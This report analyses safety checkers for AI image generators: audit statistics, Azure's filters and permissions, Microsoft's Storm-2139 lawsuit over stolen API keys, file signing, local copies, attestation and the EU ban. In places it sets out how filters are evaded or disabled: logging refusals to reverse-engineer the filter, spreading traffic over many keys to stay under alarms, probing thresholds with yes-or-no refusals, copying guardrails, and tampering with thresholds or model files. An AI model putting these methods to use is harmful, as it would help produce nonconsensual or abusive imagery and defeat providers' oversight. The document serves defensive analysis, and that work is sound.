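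Even small grading errors matter at these rates. About 78% of the attempts produced a picture that the user could see, and an automatic grader classified those pictures as harmful or harmless. If it wrongly marked 1% of the harmless ones as harmful, those errors alone would account for about 0.8 of the published 1.09 percentage points. If it missed harmful pictures, the true figure would be higher than the published one.

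### What black-box audits can't show

Someone who tests a hosted service from outside often cannot tell which component caused a refusal. Suppose an auditor sends 100 harmful prompts and gets 80 refusals, 15 harmless pictures and 5 harmful ones. If the prompt checker made all 80 refusals, the image checker received 5 harmful pictures and caught none of them. If every refusal came from the image checker stopping a harmful picture, it caught 80 of 85, or 94%. The auditor's results fit both cases, but the company needs a new image checker in the first case and a better prompt checker in the second.

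Jang and colleagues could separate the layers because they ran open generators on their own computers. This also let them test Stable Diffusion's filter four years after Rando and colleagues did. A hosted service may change within months. OpenAI states in its 2026 cards for Images 2.0 and Images 2.5 that it has changed its safety models continuously since the GPT-4o release. Villa and colleagues told OpenAI in October 2024 about a weakness in DALL·E 3's interface. By the time their paper appeared in August 2025, OpenAI had launched the GPT-4o generator, which has a different design. Their diagnosis may apply to other systems that combine a language model with a separate image model, but it isn't evidence about OpenAI's current system.

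Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues (2026), in *RISE*, report that services often block prompts that used to work and that the automatic judges in earlier studies are unreliable. They also report that success rates once put as high as about 30% fall to near zero under stricter grading. Unreliable judges distort results most when real failures are rare. If 1% of pictures are harmful and a judge flags all of those but also 5% of the harmless ones, the measured rate is about 6%, and most of the flagged pictures are harmless.

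An auditor who sends 300 independent prompts and gets no harmful picture can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%. Sending the same prompt 300 times would show much less, particularly if the service stores refused prompts, because the auditor might then count one refusal 300 times.

No audit of this kind shows how often real users succeed, which depends on how many of them try, which prompts they choose and how long they persist. OpenAI itself warns that its test prompts don't reflect how often such requests arise in normal use. The company also gives an unaudited figure of 3 billion images a week. If each image is one request, its 1.09% rate would mean about 33,000 harmful pictures reaching users every week if one request in a thousand resembled the test prompts, or about 330 if one in 100,000 did. Only the company's own records could show which number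 is closer, and people would need to check them because the company's classifiers can't count the pictures they miss.

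## Access controls and the incidents that tested them

Most of the attacks in the earlier sections get easier as the attacker's access grows. A company that can't make its checker much harder to fool can still limit who sends it requests, reads its files and changes its settings. Microsoft described a real test of such limits in a lawsuit it filed in December 2024. It accused a group of using stolen credentials to make prohibited pictures through the Azure OpenAI Service, which lets other companies use OpenAI's models on Microsoft's computers.

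### Keeping the checker on the provider's servers

If the generator and the checker both run on the provider's computers, users have to go through the checker to get an image. They can't delete it, replace it or read its weights. They can still try to fool it, because evasion requires only the ability to send requests, or use someone else's account.

Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) describes such an arrangement in some detail. On Azure, classifiers check both the prompt and the result, and sort content into four kinds of harm (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm) and four levels of severity. A further step rewrites every prompt for the image generator DALL·E, partly to deal with depictions of public figures.

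Wherever the checker runs, it must finish before the user receives the output. Azure customers can choose an "asynchronous" filter, which returns content immediately and reports violations later, so users can receive prohibited content even when nobody has tampered with the filter. The surrounding software must also block an image if the checker returns no result.

### Permission to read or change the checker

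The complaint also shows that one hosted filter involves many different permissions. The last column of this table is inference, because Microsoft doesn't discuss what a thief could do with each permission.

| Permission | Who holds it on Azure | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Send prompts and receive pictures | anyone with a customer's key or login token | make pictures at the customer's expense |
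| Adjust the filter's severity settings | customers, within limits | loosen the filter for that customer |
| Control the filter fully | customers whom Microsoft has approved | perhaps switch it off for that customer |
| Read flagged prompts and pictures | authorised employees, with a manager's approval | study what the filter catches |
| Change the classifiers | presumably Microsoft alone | weaken the filter for every customer |

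Permission to change a threshold should be protected as strictly as permission to change the weights. Setting the threshold higher than any image can score disables the checker, although it still runs and returns verdicts. Deleting a single entry from a concept list is harder to notice, because the checker continues to block the other listed concepts.

A company can guard against this by requiring a second person to approve each change and by running the checker on a fixed set of harmful pictures before and after. Because the set is fixed, any verdict that flips is a direct effect of the change, and no statistics are needed to interpret it. The set has to include pictures for every concept on the list, or the test may miss a deleted entry, and even a complete set won't reveal a backdoor.

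Microsoft lets employees review customers' prompts only when they need to, after a manager approves the request, and only from specially secured workstations. A stolen employee password should therefore give an attacker very little access. Microsoft describes this rule only for customers' data, but it would work equally well for a safety module's thresholds and concept lists.

Restricting read access to the checker protects it less than restricting write access. If the checker uses a public encoder, attackers already have the part most useful to them, as the tests on LAION's detector showed.

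### Separating the checker from the generator

Someone who can change both the image generator and its safety checker can poison the generator and alter the checker so that it misses the result. If the two models require separate permissions, an attacker needs two break-ins. Suppose each set of permissions has a 2% chance (an invented figure) of being compromised during a year. If the two break-ins are independent, the chance of both is 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or one in 2,500. If one administrator's account grants both sets of permissions, the chance is still 2%.

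Azure separates some of these powers. One interface creates resources and deploys models, another handles fine-tuning and file uploads, and a third generates images. A customer's key is meant for content requests, which suggests that someone who steals a key can't redeploy models. But Microsoft classes both fine-tuning and image generation as "data plane" work and doesn't specify whether one key works for both. All the Azure AI services also share the same interface for managing resources, so a flaw there could affect much more than one filter.

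### The stolen keys

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that somebody was using its customers' API keys to make prohibited content. An API key is a string of characters that a program sends with each request to prove which customer is asking. Azure's keys have 52 random letters and digits. Even if the letters were all lower case, that would allow 36⁵², or about 10⁸¹, possible keys, so an attacker can't feasibly guess one and has to find or steal it.

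The group found exposed credentials on public websites, Masada wrote in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content*, a post that appeared when the court unsealed the case in January 2025. Credentials can be exposed when a programmer publishes code and forgets that it contains a key. Microsoft is more cautious in the complaint, where it alleges systematic theft from several customers but admits that it doesn't know how the group got every key.

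Microsoft alleges that the group then built two programs. One gave users a simple form for requesting pictures. The other, a reverse proxy server, forwarded the requests to Azure with stolen credentials attached. Buyers could therefore use the service without writing code. Azure OpenAI accepts only customers who meet Microsoft's criteria, so the stolen keys also let them bypass that screening.

Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139 in *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) and divides it into creators of the tools, providers who adapted and supplied them, and users. It alleges that the users made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented. A stolen key gives access to the service but doesn't bypass the filter. Of the seven unidentified users Microsoft is suing, three had unlawful access but don't appear to have made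 anything that broke the rules.

A federal judge authorised Microsoft to seize a website that the group used (Law360, *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network*, 2024). The court also issued a preliminary injunction. The account of what the group did comes from Microsoft, and neither order is a verdict on it.

Most Azure services use keys by default, which made the theft more useful, because a key works for anyone who holds it until somebody replaces it. Microsoft advises customers with live products to replace keys with its login system, Entra ID, and give each user a role, or else to monitor their keys and change them regularly. A credential that expires after an hour would be useless to someone who found it in published code the next day. But it wouldn't stop an intruder inside the customer's network, who could keep taking new ones, or a customer who signs up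 under his own name and misuses the service.

### Whether anyone altered a checker

Some of Microsoft's language suggests that the group changed the safety system itself. The company wrote in its February 2025 post that the group "altered the capabilities of these services", and in its complaint that the defendants used technical means to get around the normal operation of the content filters.

Microsoft's detailed allegations concern only what went into the Azure service and what came out. Microsoft alleges that the group's software changed fields in the requests it sent, including the address where Azure delivered the results, and tried to stop the service from rewriting prompts. The software also allegedly recorded which prompts the filter refused, and could remove the information that identified a picture as a product of Azure. Microsoft doesn't allege that anybody changed a classifier,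 its weights, its thresholds or a customer's filter settings.

By Microsoft's account, the group stole access and tried to evade an intact checker. Microsoft's response fits this reading, because it replaced the stolen credentials and added safeguards but doesn't mention restoring a damaged classifier.

The complaint leaves open a third possibility, that one of the stolen keys belonged to a customer with permission for looser filtering. The thieves could then have made some of their pictures without altering or evading anything. Microsoft kept the prompts and pictures out of its filings to stop them from spreading, so outsiders can't check how the pictures got through the filter. They also can't calculate how often the filter failed, because Microsoft doesn't give the number of attempts.

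The lawsuit also tests whether American law prohibits evading a filter. Microsoft argues that its filtering software is a copyrighted work and that the group broke the law against circumventing technical protection. Under each of two claims, it seeks $200 to $2,500 per act for at least 2,500 acts, or $500,000 to $6.25 million per claim at that minimum count. A court could accept the argument about stolen keys without deciding whether evading a filter from one's own account is also unlawful. A broad ruling might worry researchers who audit commercial filters by trying to get past them.

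### Monitoring and query limits

Monitoring can stop somebody from making more harmful images after the first one gets through. Azure's system tracks how often and how severely each customer's requests trigger the classifiers. Employees may then review the flagged material, and Microsoft informs the customer by email. That email may be the customer's first sign that somebody has stolen their key.

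A system that counts violations by customer can miss an attacker who uses many customers' keys. If an alarm goes off after 100 violations by one customer in a day, a group that causes 1,000 violations through one key will trigger it, but a group that spreads them evenly over 20 keys won't, because each key has only 50. The provider can detect this by comparing requests across accounts and noticing, for example, that unrelated customers are suddenly sending similar prompts. Microsoft alleges that the proxy distributed its traffic over a list of Azure addresses, but doesn't claim that the purpose was to stay below an alarm threshold.

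The abuse also continued for weeks after Microsoft discovered it in late July. The company dates the fraudulent traffic from July 26 to at least September 17, or 53 days, and says that replacing the customers' credentials stopped the thefts. The group may have moved to new keys as old ones failed, or Microsoft may have needed time to find every affected customer. Either way, Masada's statement that the company revoked access "upon discovery" makes the process sound quicker than the dates suggest.

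Monitoring requires storing prompts and results, which creates a privacy problem. Azure normally keeps them for up to 30 days, but customers with confidential data and a low risk of misuse can apply to switch the storage off. That is reasonable for a hospital, for example, although a thief with the hospital's key would leave much less evidence.

Query limits work best against attacks that need many attempts. The masks that turned a public classifier into a face sorter took up to about 26 million queries to find. With a limit of 1,000 queries a day per account, that many queries would take one account about 71 years, but 1,000 accounts could make them in 26 days. The limit therefore depends on controls that keep attackers from opening or stealing many accounts. It does not stop an attacker who develops an attack on a public copy of the encoder and sends the service only the final version.

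Copying a checker may not take many queries. Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) report in *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack* that they closely approximated the guardrails of three commercial language models from the models' answers alone, for less than $85 in fees. A usage limit loose enough for ordinary business customers may therefore not stop someone from copying a text guardrail, though an image checker could cost more or less to copy.

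### What a refusal gives away

Customers can tell from Azure's response which layer blocked their content. Azure returns an error if the filter rejects the prompt, and marks the response as filtered if the filter rejects part of the output. A successful response also includes the rewritten prompt.

Microsoft alleges that the group's software used this information. The software allegedly showed users when the content policy had caused a refusal, and the proxy logged the filter's decisions. Microsoft says these features, together with programmed access to the service, "enabled Defendants to reverse engineer" ways around the filter. The audits had suggested hiding such details, which Microsoft alleges the group exploited outside a laboratory. But Microsoft has an interest in presenting the defendants as sophisticated, and it gives no figures for how much the logs helped.

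Less informative refusals slow some attacks more than others. Suppose a checker scores pictures from 0 to 1, and an attacker who can make a picture with any score wants to find the threshold to within 0.001. If refusals state the threshold, the attacker needs one attempt. If the service answers only yes or no, the attacker can try 0.5, then the middle of the remaining half, and so on. Ten attempts are enough, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Real attackers have many more directions to explore and can't control the score so directly, so hiding details should slow them more than this. Still, needing ten attempts instead of one makes little difference unless the service also limits attempts.

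Vague refusals make it hard for honest developers to know whether to change their own software or tell a user to rephrase. A service could return only a plain refusal to the program that sent the prompt and record the reasons in a log that requires a separate login. The developer could then look up why the prompt was refused, while someone using a stolen key would see only whether it was refused.

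### Checksums, signatures and safe file formats

Access controls on a running service don't help if the checker was already corrupt when the company installed it. A publisher records a file's *checksum*, a short number computed from its contents, so that others can tell whether their copy is the same. For example, if a file consists of the numbers 12, 7 and 30, and the checksum is their sum, 49, then changing the 7 to 9 makes the sum 51 and reveals the change. But an attacker could hide it by also changing the 30 to 28, which brings the sum back to 49. Real checksums use a cryptographic function for which nobody knows a practical way to find such a compensating change.

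An intruder who controls the download page can replace both the file and its published checksum. If the checksum is digitally signed, a user who already has the publisher's public key can detect the replacement, because the intruder can't sign the new checksum.

A signature shows who signed a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the file was sound when signed. Criminals can also obtain signing certificates. internetcases' *Computer Crime* describes a separate case in which a court granted Microsoft a preliminary injunction against people accused of using fraudulently obtained certificates to make malware look legitimate. That case concerned ordinary software, but a company that trusted every validly signed model would have the same weakness. It is safer to accept signatures only from a short list of publishers.

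The company also has to decide what to sign and check. For a filter like Stable Diffusion's, the stored concepts, the thresholds and the program that compares them matter as much as the encoder's weights. Even a complete check of the model's files can miss an attack. *DiffusionHijack* (You, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) showed in a laboratory demonstration that tampered supporting software can control a generator's pictures while the model files stay identical to the official release. The remedy is to apply the same checks to the software packages around the model and to the full system image that the company installs on its servers.

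Opening a model file can be dangerous in itself. Some formats, including Python's pickle format, can contain instructions that run when a program loads the file. These instructions could copy the company's credentials or switch the checker off from outside, without having to make the checker misclassify anything. Formats that hold only numbers and their labels, such as safetensors, prevent this. They don't protect against poisoned weights, which are also just numbers. They also don't help if the user has to run a program that came with the model, which is where the architectural backdoors in the second section were hidden.

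### Copies on the user's own computer

All the controls described so far assume that the company running the checker wants it to work. Users who download an open generator run the whole system themselves and can leave out the checker. A signature doesn't prevent this, because nothing forces them to verify it, and those who want unfiltered pictures have no reason to.

Xiahou and colleagues measured how much some removable safety modules slow down image generation. Three methods that steer the picture while it forms made a fast version of Stable Diffusion between 14.4% and 125.8% slower, which the researchers convert to roughly $110 to $960 for every million pictures. A small image checker may add much less delay. Still, people can remove a safety module just to save time, even if they don't want harmful pictures.

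In the Azure case, the group's software was useful only while it had working keys to Microsoft's servers, so Microsoft could disable it by replacing the keys. A downloaded generator runs without contacting a server, so its publisher has no access to revoke. Later versions can have better safeguards, but the old files keep working.

The publisher's remaining option is to change the generator itself before releasing it, by filtering the training data or erasing concepts, but these methods have the weaknesses described earlier. Other services, such as social networks, can also check pictures when users upload them, whichever generator made them. Users cannot tamper with those checkers, but the checks don't cover pictures that people keep or send privately.

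### Licences, hosting rules and hardware attestation

A licence can require everyone who runs a generator to keep its safety checker or an equivalent one. This should influence companies that have a reputation and assets to lose, and it gives the publisher grounds to sue them if they breach the licence. It has much less effect on anonymous users at home, because nobody sees their breaches.

The Azure case shows that contracts have the same limit in a hosted service. Microsoft's customer agreement prohibits working around technical limitations and makes each customer responsible for what others do with the account. The alleged thieves were using other people's accounts, so the agreement bound them less clearly than it bound the customers whose keys had been stolen.

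Sites that host models can refuse generators with the safety checker removed, or versions trained to undress people in photographs. This makes such files harder to find and discourages casual users, but determined users can go elsewhere. Microsoft alleges that the Storm-2139 group offered its image-generation program through a simple public page and needed no web server of its own for it, so moving to another page would have taken little effort. Removing a download page also doesn't affect copies that people have already saved.

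*Hardware attestation* is meant to extend the publisher's control to a computer it doesn't own. The publisher releases the generator's weights only in encrypted form. When a user starts the system, a protected part of the processor computes a checksum of the loaded software and signs it with a key built into the chip. The publisher's server compares the checksum with those of approved versions, all of which include the checker. If it matches one, the server sends the decryption key, and the weights are decrypted inside the protected part of the processor.

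A user who deletes the checker changes the checksum and gets no key. In effect, the protected part of his computer works like one of the provider's servers, so he can still try to fool the checker with an altered prompt. He might also find a flaw in the chip, which he owns and can take apart. One successful break would let him copy the decrypted weights and publish them.

Attestation can't restrict generators whose weights are already public, since anyone can run them on ordinary hardware. It would also remove much of what people value in open models, including the freedom to study and modify them. It is better suited to a company installing a private generator on a customer's premises than to a public release.

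### What the European ban asks of providers

From 2 December 2026, providers of image generators in the European Union will also have a legal reason to maintain safeguards. According to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 adds prohibitions to the EU's AI Act covering intimate imagery of identifiable people without their consent and child sexual abuse material.

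The ban can cover an ordinary generator that wasn't designed to make such pictures. The EU's announcement of the political deal behind the regulation, reproduced in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, lists three prohibited acts. A company may not put a system on the EU market for the purpose of making this material. It may not put one on the market "without reasonable safety measures" to prevent it. A deployer, meaning an organisation or person that uses the system, may not use it for that purpose. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), which describes the final regulation, also reports that the ban extends beyond systems designed for the purpose.

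Regulators and courts will have to decide what "reasonable" means for a particular generator, because the standard is flexible. A hosted service could point to its prompt and image checkers, its monitoring and its protection of customers' keys. It would presumably also need test results, because a checker that misses a third of explicit images in busy scenes is a doubtful safeguard even if nobody can remove it.

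The ban also depends on consent, which a checker can't detect from an image. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* describes the required consent as "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit". A nudity detector also can't determine whether a realistic face belongs to a real person. A provider could respond by blocking all sexual pictures, or all those that start from an uploaded photograph or a person's name. That would also block pictures of adults who had consented, unless the provider could verify their consent another way.

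The rule on child sexual abuse material applies regardless of consent. It allows a "without right" defence where national law provides one, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Organisations that have to test detectors for such material would need to know whether their country's law gives them that defence.

For downloadable generators, it is hard to say whether a checker counts as a reasonable measure if the user can delete it. The ban applies to the product as it reaches the market, so a regulator could accept that including a checker was enough. The regulator could also decide that a checker so easily and predictably removed was never a serious safeguard, and expect changes to the generator itself. The second reading seems closer to the purpose of the rule, but publishers would then need a lasting kind of erasure that researchers haven't yet achieved.

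The ban on use may not apply to someone who removes the checker at home. The AI Act's original definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for a personal, non-professional activity, so other laws would have to cover them.

European Digital Rights, a network of civil-liberties groups, argues in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that lawmakers rushed the new prohibitions and inserted them through the wrong process, although the Act already had a procedure for updating its list of prohibitions. It also points out that companies can still export AI systems that are prohibited within the EU. A provider could then add safeguards only to the version it sells in Europe.
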